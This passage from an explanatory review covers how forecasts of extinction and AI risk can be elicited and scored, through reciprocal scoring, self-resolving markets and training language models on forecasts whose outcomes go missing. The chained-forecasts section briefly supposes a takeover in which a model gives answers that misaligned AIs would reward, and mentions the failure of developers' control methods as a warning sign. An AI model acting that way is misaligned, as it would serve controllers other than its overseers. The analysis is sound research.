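The researchers also asked the superforecasters about popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The best of these was worth only 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

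The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the new method. The superforecasters who rated the questions had also helped to select them, and the platform questions were chosen for popularity rather than for how informative they were about extinction. A single opinion can also dominate an average. One superforecaster saw a 0.5% chance that AI would shut people out of banking and voting by 2030, but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That scenario accounted for half of this person's estimate of extinction risk, which gave the question a value of 25%. The average value among the other seven superforecasters was about 0.5%.

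The more serious limitation is that the value of information is calculated from the forecaster's own conditional probabilities, which nobody can score properly. A question can get a high value because the forecaster is badly wrong about what the precursor would mean. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants again after the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as they predicted. If the forecaster in the example moves to 10% after a disaster, she has been consistent, but 10% may still be far too high or too low. Conditional forecasting is also difficult, and participants often first gave answers implying that extinction together with the precursor was more likely than extinction alone.

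Most of the disagreement about AI seems to lie in these conditional probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for questions that would bring them closer together. The worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer in 2030 to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Even a perfect record on precursors would therefore leave most of the dispute unresolved.

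Forecasters can enter all three kinds of estimate in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series based on the study. It includes the extinction question, a question on each of four precursors, and a pair of conditional questions for each precursor. The series runs until July 2100, and the conditional questions have the same incentive problem as the extinction question.

### Chained forecasts

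A chain of short-term forecasts might avoid the need to choose a precursor. Forecasters today would predict the probability that people in 2030 will give to extinction by 2100. In 2030, forecasters would predict the probability that people will give in 2035, and so on. Each forecaster would get a score within about five years.

The method relies on the *law of iterated expectations*, under which a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. The forecaster in the example expects to say 10% in 2030 if there has been an AI disaster and 1% if there hasn't. The weighted average is 2.8%, which is her probability today. If everyone reasons as she does and the organiser penalises the squared error, 2.8% is also her best prediction of the 2030 forecast. If the organiser penalises the absolute error instead, her best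 prediction is the median, 1%.

The chain also needs a final forecast that somebody checks against the outcome. In *Recursive forecasting*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun proposes using chains with AI models that care only about rewards they will receive soon. To forecast a November election in August, a developer would ask the model to predict its own September answer. The September answer would predict the October answer, and the October answer would forecast the election itself. The developer would then score the October forecast against the result. Arun calls this last step essential, because without it the model could give any answer as long as its later answers matched.

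A question about extinction has no such last step. People forecasting in 2095 who care only about their scores should report zero. Forecasters in 2090 can foresee this and should predict zero too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier forecaster, back to the present. Everyone then gets a perfect score without revealing anything about the risk. If the 2095 forecasters report honestly for some other reason, the chain rewards earlier forecasters for predicting those honest forecasts, but nobody checks whether they are accurate.

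Chains also leave out any extinction that happens before the next forecast. Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, with 4% before 2030 and 6% afterwards. If humanity reaches 2030, she expects people who share her views to put the remaining risk at 6/96, or 6.25%. Her best prediction is therefore 6.25%, because it will be scored only if humanity survives to make the 2030 forecast. The organiser could announce that a missing forecast counts as 100%, but nobody would be alive to apply the rule. Each later link in the chain likewise leaves out the risk of extinction during its own period.

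An AI takeover could leave the scoring system running under new control. Arun warns that a model might then give the answers it expects misaligned AIs to reward. One suggested solution is to end the chain at an earlier warning sign, such as the failure of the methods developers use to control their models. The sign would have to appear well before any takeover, or the AIs that took over might reverse the training soon after it happened. But the chain would then forecast only the warning sign, and any estimate of how likely that sign is to lead to a takeover would still be unscored.

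Small biases can accumulate too. Suppose a model is slightly biased toward high numbers, and each version correctly predicts that the next will be too. Under the Brier rule, the biases add up, so half a percentage point at each of 14 links would add seven points, more than twice the 2.8% in the example. Under the logarithmic rule, Arun finds that the bias can grow exponentially. Training on the errors should correct this on questions such as elections, where the last forecast is scored against a real result.

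A commenter on *Higher order forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that ordinary markets already work somewhat like a chain. A trader who expects the price to rise next week can buy now and sell then, without waiting for the outcome. But with a contract on extinction, each buyer needs to find a later buyer, and the last holder can't make money from it.

### Questions that assume survival

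Some questions cover only futures in which people survive, so that winners can collect their winnings. In Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, which closes in 2200, traders bet on the reason for the good outcome. An "okay" outcome must achieve at least 20% of the value of the best possible future, and people alive today must not die or suffer some other awful fate. In March 2026 the leading answer, at 17%, was that something simple works, such as training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for being kind. The second, at 15%, was that making AI safe by fairly ordinary methods turns out to be easier than Yudkowsky predicts.

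*AI doom markets* includes a question about how AI will have killed everyone, if it does. No answer can ever pay out, because everyone would be dead if one were correct. When the post appeared, the leading answer was that AI would gradually take over the world's resources, and the second was an engineered pandemic.

Even if the prices in the first market reflect traders' real beliefs, they don't show how likely an okay outcome is. Two traders who put that chance at 90% and 1% should both pay 17 mana for the leading answer if they think it would explain 17% of the okay outcomes. A commenter on *Manifold If okay AGI why* pointed out that every price is conditional on success, which may itself be very unlikely. The market's description also warns that a list of 15 ways to succeed can make success seem more likely than it is.

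The prices are also a poor guide to what people should work on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is easy to make safe, in which case humanity succeeds whatever it does. In the other 90% of cases, only a treaty can help, and it has a 5% chance of working. AI is then easy to make safe in 69% of successful futures, and a treaty works in the other 31%. A reader might conclude that the treaty matters less, although it is the only thing in the example that anyone can affect.

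Comparing prices in two markets gives a little more information. In the earlier example of a treaty on dangerous research, a contract that paid as soon as governments signed would be worth 67 cents, and one that paid only after the danger had passed would be worth about 71 cents, ignoring the cost of waiting. The ratio, 1.056, suggests that the treaty is associated with a better chance of survival. But the ratio would be the same whether the extinction risk was 10% and fell to 5% with the treaty, or was 55% and fell to 52.5%.

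### Asking survivors what the risk had been

Survivors could also judge how high the risk had been. In Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign*, a panel of experts in 2100 is to estimate how likely humanity had been to survive from the start of 2024. Traders today bet on the panel's estimate.

The experts will state their answer as a *beta distribution*, which describes uncertainty about a probability with two numbers, α and β. The average probability of survival is α/(α + β). Seeing humanity survive adds 1 to α. Since the experts will know that humanity survived, the market subtracts 1 from their α to remove the effect of that knowledge. If they choose α = 9 and β = 1, their average estimate of the extinction risk is 10%, and the correction raises it to 11%.

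That correction works if survival is all the experts have learned, but by 2100 they will probably know much more about how dangerous the century was. Suppose that in 2024 the world was equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 90% risk of extinction. Panels survive more often in the safe world, so ten out of eleven surviving panels would be there. If the experts can tell which world they are in, they will report 0% or 90%, and a trader who predicts the panel honestly should expect an average of about 8%, even though the overall risk was 45%. Subtracting 1 hardly helps, because experts who are confident about a probability choose a large α or β.

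Researchers disagree about whether survivors who study the past will underestimate the risk in a similar way. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that they will, using a model in which a catastrophe has probability P and humanity survives it with probability Q. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that survivors find such a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

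If P is 10% and Q is 20%, this is only 2.2%. The formula is the same as the one for the best report, with a = Q and b = 1. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* makes the related point that all observers find their own species has survived, however common catastrophes are. It suggests using evidence without this bias. If cosmic catastrophes were very frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours, so the Earth's fairly late formation puts an upper limit on their frequency.

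*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) rejects the claim that estimates from the historical record are biased because some histories would have left nobody to observe them. One issue is whether people can treat their own survival as evidence of safety. If they can, a record without catastrophes is evidence of safety, because such a record is more likely in a safe world. Otherwise, the absence of a catastrophe that would have killed everyone is no evidence about the risk, because people could not have observed any other record.

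The Manifold rule subtracts survival from the experts' evidence, on the assumption that they counted it. Experts who don't consider survival evidence might start with α = 8 and β = 1, an extinction risk of 11%. The rule would then subtract evidence they had never added and raise the risk to 12.5%.

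## Scoring forecasters against one another

Several proposals score a forecaster against the forecasts of other well-informed people instead of against the outcome. The organiser can pay her as soon as those forecasts are in, whereas people who bet on what a panel will say in 2100 must wait until then for their money. The organiser can also observe the forecasts whether or not humanity later dies out, so the forecaster no longer gains by reporting a lower probability than she believes. However, her reward now depends on what other people write, and they may be careless, mistaken or trying to guess what she will write.

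### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two separate teams. Both teams answer the same question, and each forecaster's prize depends on the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median. If she puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the other team's median is 3%, her penalty is 0.02², or 0.0004. The organiser can calculate the penalty as soon as both teams have answered.

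Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another may not need to think about the question at all. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0 without effort, find a figure of 100 million in a quick search, or build a serious model and arrive at 500 million. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If Anna and Charlie write 0, Bob does best to write 0 too, and the same goes for 100 million and 500 million. There are therefore three equilibria, in which no forecaster can do better by changing only their own answer. The organiser wants the answer that comes from hard work, but she can't recognise it because she is running the contest to find out what it is.

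Karger and colleagues rule out the two lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, and that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer. Nobody can then win without matching Anna's answer, so Bob and Charlie also work hard if the prize is worth the effort. They don't need to know who the hard worker is, and the argument still holds with a million forecasters.

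But the argument depends on a prize that requires everybody to match. Under the rule that Karger and colleagues recommend for real tournaments, one hard worker isn't enough, because if eleven of the twelve people on the other team write 100 million, the team's median is 100 million whatever the twelfth writes. About half of the forecasters must work hard, and the rest must expect them to.

### Reasons to report something else

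Karger and colleagues list four ways in which the method could fail, and suggest remedies:

- A forecaster may think that the other team is biased and adjust her answer to match. Choosing people with strong records gives her less reason to expect a bias.
- She may know something that the other team doesn't, such as the contents of an untranslated article, and leave it out because it won't affect their median. Large teams that share information make this less likely. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.
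- She may be lazy. Organisers can require visible contributions to the team's discussion, or hold a separate competition for the best written reasoning.
- She may agree on an answer with a friend on the other team. Organisers can keep membership anonymous, monitor how people reach their forecasts and use more than two teams.

Private information causes a further problem when the forecasters start from a shared opinion. Suppose everybody begins at 50%, and each person then finds one piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. A forecaster who finds alarming evidence believes 80%. She can work out that a given opponent has a 68% chance of having found alarming evidence too, in which case he believes 80%, and otherwise he believes 20%. Her best prediction of an honest opponent's report is therefore

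0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20% = 61%.

But if he reasons as she does, he will report 61% or 39%, and her best prediction falls to 54%. Repeating the argument brings everyone back to 50%, where they started, and the organiser learns nothing from their evidence. Waggoner and Chen proved more generally in 2014 that paying two people for agreement elicits only what is common knowledge between them. Teams that pool their evidence have less of this problem, because each can expect the other to have found much the same things. Forecasters who care about the truth for its own sake will also stay closer to what they believe.

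### Tests on questions that resolved

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. After exclusions, 1,284 people answered ten questions about what would happen on 30 June, including the price of oil, the number of new COVID-19 cases in India and the highest temperature in Central Park. For each quantity they gave a best guess and four other points describing their uncertainty.

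The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes on the accuracy of their forecasts, measured by a Brier score. Another competed for the same prizes by coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The researchers did not score the third group's forecasts and awarded its prizes by lottery. They compared every group's forecasts with what had happened on 30 June and measured error in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, so lower numbers are better.

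| Group | People | Median error of best guesses | Median error of all five points | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring was about as good as Brier scoring on best guesses (p = 0.40) and clearly better than no scoring (p = 0.001). With all five points included, it was slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03) but better than no scoring.

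All of these questions resolved within a month, which was necessary for measuring accuracy but also gave the superforecasters a real outcome to predict and a prize for getting it right. Nobody can reward them for being right about extinction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 such methods, adds that the participants were predicting a panel they had reason to think was much better informed than they were. He considers this closer to *proxy scoring* than to two equal teams predicting each other. Proxy scoring compares each forecast with a combined forecast that people trust more than their own.

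The instructions may also explain part of the result. They told the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Lehmann's review finds that statements like this make people more honest even when they know nothing about the scoring method. In one experiment it describes, people who would not have to pay said they would donate 77% of their earnings. Others, who were told that honest answers would earn them the most, said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the money was real. The Brier group received a similar assurance but the unscored group did not, so only the comparison between the two scored groups is fair in this respect.

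Participants don't seem to have been very good at guessing what the panel would say. For new cases in India, the panel's median was about 75,000, while the reciprocal group's was 122,000 and the Brier group's was 118,000. Perhaps most people in the reciprocal group forecast the number of cases and hoped that the experts would agree, in which case the method worked because people didn't try to exploit it.

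In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 hypothetical policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but no one could observe what the policies would have done.

Nineteen of these forecasters later completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and that their reports then differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought it might lack information they had. So experienced forecasters were aware of the weaknesses on Karger and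 colleagues' list, and some acted on them.

Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which paying for agreement made people less honest. Gao and colleagues tested *peer prediction*, which pays a person according to how well her report predicts somebody else's. In each round, workers on Amazon's online task marketplace saw a simple private signal and reported on it. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while a group on fixed pay was more truthful. Lehmann points out that coordinating was easy because the game was very simple, ran for many rounds and displayed the possible payments. Telling the truth also took no effort, whereas an honest forecast of a complicated event requires research, which a fixed fee does not encourage.

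A 2025 study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues, which Lehmann also reviews, is more encouraging. In it, proxy scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than asking without an incentive, and did about as well as the Brier rule. Rare events are an obvious comparison for extinction, but squared distance hardly separates very small probabilities. If the other team's median is 0.1%, a forecaster who reports 1% receives a penalty of only 0.00008. Lehmann considers the evidence for such methods too sparse and weak to recommend using them in policy or business yet.

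### Markets that close at random

In reciprocal scoring, the two teams work in parallel and neither sees the other's evidence. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and give their own probability, so evidence accumulates. After each report the market closes with a small fixed probability, so no trader knows whether she will be the last. The last trader is the reference agent, and her report takes the place of the outcome in scoring.

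Let r be the last report, q a trader's own report and q₀ the report just before hers. She receives

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

This is what Hanson's market design would pay her on average, under the logarithmic rule, if the event's probability were exactly r, the last report. The payment is highest when her own report, q, equals r, so a trader who can't influence the last report should give her best prediction of it. The negative of r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q) is called the *cross-entropy* of the two forecasts.

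The organiser pays the last few traders a flat fee. If the market has a 2% chance of closing after each report, it has 50 traders on average. If the last ten receive the flat fee, each trader has about an 18% chance of being one of them.

The argument for honesty relies on the law of iterated expectations, as a chain of forecasts does. If a trader reports her probability honestly, and later traders trust her report and add their own evidence, the last report will on average equal that probability. Her honest report is therefore also her best prediction of r.

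She might score even higher by misleading the later traders, because the formula rewards agreement on an extreme number more than agreement near 50%. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which a trader believes 49% but can credibly claim to have evidence for 99%, and the only later trader knows almost nothing. The honest report scores −0.693 and the false one scores −0.055, before the previous trader's score is subtracted.

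Later evidence removes this temptation. Suppose a market stands at 50%, and a trader will find either alarming evidence, which would justify 90%, or mildly reassuring evidence, which would justify 40%. She finds the reassuring evidence. Later traders will believe her if she reports either of those numbers and will ignore any other report from her. Each of them also has an independent piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time.

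| Later pieces of evidence | Average last report if she says 40% | If she says 90% | Her expected payment if she says 40% | If she says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 90% | 0.020 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 40% | 82% | 0.020 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 40% | 71% | 0.020 | −0.049 |
| 5 | 40% | 54% | 0.020 | −0.423 |

A trader earns more by lying when at most one piece of evidence follows her report, but with two or more, later traders correct so much of the false report that she earns more by being honest. The last few traders therefore get a flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough later evidence, honest reporting is strictly the best policy for every trader who expects the others to be honest and to believe one another. The weaker each trader's evidence may be, the more traders the market needs after her.

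There are other equilibria, including one in which everybody repeats the opening number. But a trader who repeats the previous report has q equal to q₀ and receives nothing, whereas under reciprocal scoring two lazy teams that agree on a number collect the full prize.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires traders to be rational and indifferent to risk, and to know this about one another. They must also have a *common prior*, meaning that they would all give the same probability if they had the same evidence. People who disagree about extinction don't appear to meet this condition. Rational people with a common prior who keep exchanging their honest probabilities must eventually agree, according to a line of work that began with a 1976 theorem by Aumann. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, the worried group's median was still 20% after eight weeks,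 and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Without a common prior, a trader's payment depends on which group the last trader belongs to, so her best report depends on her guess about that.

Self-resolving markets also assume that traders' evidence is independent once the outcome is given. Two traders may both have alarming evidence because the danger is real, but not because they read the same article. Ordinary prediction markets need this assumption too to guarantee honesty. It is hard to satisfy for extinction, because most people draw on the same few arguments and surveys. Suppose ten traders read one study that justifies doubling the odds, and each treats the earlier reports as separate evidence. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024. A market that opened at 1% would end at 91%, when the study justified only about 2%. In an election market, traders who made this mistake would eventually lose money,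 but a self-resolving market pays the others according to the price set by the last of them.

Each trader's evidence must also add at least some minimum amount of information. On many questions about the distant future, it is unclear whether a fortieth trader would know anything that the first thirty-nine didn't.

### Manipulation

A simpler kind of self-resolving market pays everyone according to its price at a chosen moment. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), Peter McCluskey objects that a manipulator can push that price wherever he likes. In an ordinary market, people who bet against a manipulator profit when the outcome proves him wrong, but in a self-resolving market of this kind they can't count on that profit.

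McCluskey considers Srinivasan and colleagues' random closing of the market an important improvement. If M of the N traders push in the same direction, the chance that one of them trades last is about M/N. A few manipulators can still affect everyone's best report. If 5% of traders always say 90% and the rest would say 10%, the average last report is 14%, so a trader who cares only about her payment should say 14%. The effect is larger if later traders mistake the manipulators' reports for evidence, or if one manipulator can return under several names.

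Two options in Srinivasan and colleagues' paper would help. The organiser could average several late reports, which the paper suggests as a way to reduce the influence of uninformed traders, or could put trusted people at the end. The second option gives the earlier traders honest reports to predict, but the market then predicts the opinion of the people the organiser trusts. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) criticises an earlier design, in which a market of experts settled the main market, on similar grounds. Markets are useful partly because they can reveal who is well informed, and an organiser who already knows has less need for one.

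McCluskey also doubts that traders will stay honest if they are certain that the real outcome will never matter. He finds honesty a more reasonable assumption when there is at least a small chance of an ordinary resolution. On most questions, a small chance can make a large difference. Suppose all traders believe an event has a 10% chance, and the organiser scores a random 5% of markets against the real outcome and the rest against the last report. If we ignore a trader's influence on later traders, she should report 0.95r + 0.5% when she expects the last report to be r. If all traders follow this rule, they can agree only by reporting 10%.

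The same safeguard does harm when the question is extinction, because the organiser can apply the real outcome only if humanity survives. So a trader who puts the risk at 10% and expects the last report to be r should report about 0.955r. If all traders follow that rule, their reports can agree only at zero. An organiser who wants honest forecasts of extinction should therefore rule out resolving by the real outcome and rely on the traders' honesty.

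Leaving the market open for years would let traders learn more, but it has a similar drawback. McCluskey expects them to gather a lot of weak evidence about AI risk over time, such as how fast AI is improving and how far ahead the leading system is. He accepts that a market relying on this evidence would be biased against scenarios in which AI kills everyone before there is anything new to learn, because the last trader must have survived to make her report. A market that closes within a week avoids this bias, but the last trader will know little more than the first did.

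### Taking the question at face value

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams suggest why people might be honest even in the simpler kind of market. Traders who want to coordinate need something that is obvious to all of them, and the only obvious thing may be the question itself. They would then bet on what they think is true and expect others to do the same. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams call this the *face-value hypothesis*. They compare it to the stock market, where traders pay attention to a company's profits even though no final event reveals what a share is worth.

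An experiment compared ordinary prediction markets, which paid according to the true outcome, with self-resolving ones, which paid according to their own closing price. Six people traded in ten rounds on the proportion of black balls in a virtual urn, with three people in each type of market per round. Everybody received five random draws from the urn at one-minute intervals, and the markets closed at an unannounced time after the fifth. The average squared error of the closing price was 0.033 in the ordinary markets and 0.012 in the self-resolving ones.

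Most of that difference came from one round, in which 28% of the balls were black and the ordinary market closed at 72%. Without that round, the averages are about 0.014 and 0.013. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say the experiment was too small for statistical conclusions. Only four of the six participants could clearly explain afterwards how the two markets differed. The instructions had also described the closing price as the market's judgement of the probability, which may have encouraged people to treat it as one. Nobody tried to manipulate the prices, and the researchers suspected that even slight signs of manipulation might destroy the convention. Ahlstrom-Vij followed this with a comparative study, also called *Self-resolving information markets* (2020), and interprets its results as further support for the hypothesis.

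Urns are an especially favourable case because everybody knows how a draw bears on the answer, and there is no well-known wrong answer to coordinate on. On extinction, the most obvious answer to coordinate on may be a number that traders have already seen, such as the 1% on Metaculus. If forecasters trying to earn points lowered that number, traders who use it to predict one another will pass the distortion on, even though their own payments don't depend on survival.

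### When everyone makes the same mistake

Comparing forecasters with one another can reveal errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. In Karger and colleagues' formal model of reciprocal scoring, each forecaster receives an estimate that is right on average and becomes more precise the harder she works. A larger prize makes forecasters work harder, which improves the average forecast. The model excludes any shared bias. Suppose instead that everyone's estimate is on average three percentage points too low, and that individual errors have a standard deviation of four points. Averaging 25 independent forecasts reduces the random part of the error to 0.8 points. Extra effort that halves the variance of each forecast reduces it further, to about 0.6. The shared error is still three points, even though the two teams will agree closely.

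A forecaster who discovers the mistake has a reason not to report it. Suppose the other team's median is 1%, and she finds good evidence that the figure should be 5%. Under reciprocal scoring, reporting 5% gives her a penalty of 0.04², or 0.0016, and reporting 1% gives her none. If the question could be scored under the Brier rule whatever happened, moving from 1% to 5% would instead lower her expected penalty by the same amount. To report 5% without a penalty, she would have to persuade the other team, and the rules forbid her to talk to them.

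The COVID-19 study included a forecast that could later be checked. In August 2020, the forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of the disease in 2021 without any of the proposed policies. Their median was about 110,000, and they saw only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By 29 September 2021, almost 317,000 had died that year. One bad miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were biased. It had no effect on their bonuses, which depended only on the other team's forecasts, but with COVID-19 they at least learned that they had been wrong.

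Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that agreement is an imperfect substitute for accuracy. They call it a "silver-standard" measure and would trust it only where it demonstrably reduces random or systematic error, or helps to predict events that can be checked. They also propose *shadowing*, in which forecasters answer each long-term question and also predict the other team's answer. A later tournament on existential risk used this approach. Forecasters get feedback within days, but it teaches them about the other team. After many rounds, they may have become good at predicting other forecasters' views on extinction without learning anything about the risk itself.

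Persistent disagreement also makes a single median hard to interpret. If an organiser split the 11 worried people and 11 sceptics from the Forecasting Research Institute's project into two teams of 11, one team would always have a worried majority and the other a sceptical majority. If every worried person gave a higher number than every sceptic, the two medians would come from opposite camps. A forecaster who didn't know which team was which would do best with a number in between, possibly one that nobody believed.

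An alternative is to ask forecasters to predict each camp's forecasts separately. Karger and colleagues describe a proposal by Scoblic and others to do this for four schools of thought on China. For extinction, this would reward a sceptic for working out why worried people say 20%, and a worried person for working out why sceptics say 0.12%. The organiser could pay them immediately, and the answers would show how well each side understood the other, but not which side was right.

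## Training models on questions whose outcomes go missing

A human forecaster has to be around to collect her reward, even when the organiser scores her against other people. A language model in training doesn't collect a reward, and the developer can switch it off while waiting for the outcome. Training needs records of the forecast and the outcome, and someone to apply the update to that model or a successor.

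*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training system of that name keeps these steps apart. At 20:00 each day, a model searches the web and answers a batch of questions due to resolve the next day, and the system stores its answers. At 20:30 the next day, a program looks up the outcomes, calculates the scores and updates the model's weights. If the program can't match a question to a reliable outcome, it leaves the question out.

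Missing outcomes can lead a person to misreport her estimate of a risk, but they may make a model's estimate itself wrong. The forecaster who did best by reporting a 2.6% chance of an AI takeover still believed the chance was 20%, and a reader who knew her incentives could work that out. Training makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely, and a developer can't tell from the answers alone whether it has changed the model's estimate or only the number the model states.

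### Three ways to lose an outcome

Some questions never resolve, so they never enter the training data. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 questions that would resolve within days or weeks, and discarded any whose outcome they couldn't establish with confidence. The model's Brier penalty on separate questions from Metaculus fell by 27%. Discarding unclear questions doesn't bias the training if "yes" and "no" outcomes are equally likely to be unclear. Few questions need to be discarded. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that 3.9% of its automatically written questions had no valid outcome, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus.

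A question about extinction by 2100 has no outcome yet, so it has no direct effect on the model's training. The model's answer depends on its training text and on whatever it carries over from questions that have resolved.

In other cases, the developer records an outcome mainly when the model is still in use. Suppose a developer asks each of 1,000 specialised models whether it will be retired within a year, then retires 40% of them. The developer runs a training update for every model that stays in service but for only 10% of those it retires, because retired models usually drop out of training.

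| | What happened | What enters the training data | After counting retirements tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | 400 | 40 | 400 |
| Still in service | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Share retired | 40% | 6.25% | 40% |

If the models can't tell which of them will be retired, they get the lowest average Brier penalty by answering 6.25%, the share of retirements in the training data. The formula for the best report gives the same number with observation probabilities of 10% and 100%. Models can learn to give this answer without caring about their own survival.

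A developer might also use outcomes to train a different model from the one that made the forecasts. For example, a successor trained on the records of retired models would learn how often the developer retires its models, but the old models would still answer 6.25% if anyone ran them again. Training the successor may be enough for a developer who only wants a good forecaster in future, but it doesn't help one who wanted accurate answers from the old models while they were in service.

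The successor's training text may also have mentioned the retirements, in which case the successor would be reproducing the answers instead of forecasting them. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by using only events that happened after their model's training data ended. Checking for reproduced answers afterwards is hard. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) ran a standard test for them on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. The test still flagged four of the five, because models have more information about the period just before their training data ends and so forecast the following months better than later ones.

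### Why a developer can repair questions about shutdown

In the example, the developer can restore the 40% by giving each recorded retirement ten times the weight. This makes the result less precise, because the estimate relies on 40 retirements instead of 400. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the estimated share rises from about 1.5 percentage points to 3.9. The weight also has to be right. If the developer thinks it updates after 10% of retirements but actually updates after 5%, the trained answer is 25% instead of 40%.

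If the training method divides scores by their spread, the common step mentioned earlier, then multiplying all the scores for a question by ten changes nothing, because the spread also grows tenfold. The developer instead has to multiply the update by ten or include each recorded retirement ten times.

The developer can manage these problems because it is still there after a retirement, keeps the records and decides which updates to run. It can also avoid weighting by running an update after every retirement. *When the Model Retires* (2026) compiled 46 retirement events from the official pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of the models it retires. Lists of retirements would make a misleading training set on their own, because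 the answer for every model on them is "yes". The developer would have to add models that were still in service when their questions closed.

Training a model to make forecasts about itself is not especially hard if every outcome is recorded. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to state, at each step of a simulated household task, the probability that its current attempt would succeed. Every attempt ended in a recorded success or failure. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

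Weighting can bias a model's forecasts even when no outcomes are missing. One version of Hathidara's reward gave successes and failures equal total weight within each task. On a task with a 20% success rate, a model that couldn't tell good attempts from bad ones would do best by saying 50% instead of 20%.

None of these repairs works for extinction, because no developer would be left to run an update, however heavily it was weighted. After an AI takeover with human survivors, the records might still exist, but whoever controlled the computers would decide whether to run the update and how much weight to give it.

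Paying in advance can work for people, but it doesn't solve the problem for training either. In the design described earlier, a forecaster who reports r receives 2r − r² now and repays 2r if humanity survives. This can work for a person because she considers both possibilities before she answers, whereas an ordinary training update responds only to scores already calculated. When the payments are used as training scores, the first is highest at r = 100%, so it pushes the model's answer up. If humanity survives, the repayment brings the total to −r², which is highest at r = 0, so the two updates together favour an answer of zero in every future where anyone is left to use the model.

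### Questions chosen because they have resolved

Researchers who don't want to wait for outcomes often use *backtesting*. They give a model only information from before some past date, then ask it questions that have since resolved. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that the choice of questions can give away the answers. For example, a researcher in 2025 might test a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. In their other example, a time traveller from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The traveller can already know the answer only if it is yes.

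Paleka and colleagues found this problem in published datasets. One contained questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. At least 3.8% of them had later deadlines and had resolved early because the event happened, such as a question about a civil war in Sudan before 2036. In another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a model that knew they had already resolved.

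Questions written from news reports have a related fault, because reporters mostly write about things that happen. A small language model from 2021, trained on similar questions but given no news, correctly answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such set. Failures can also disappear from the news. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists write less about it afterwards, so a program that turns articles into questions is unlikely to produce one about the company's revenue that autumn, which would be zero.

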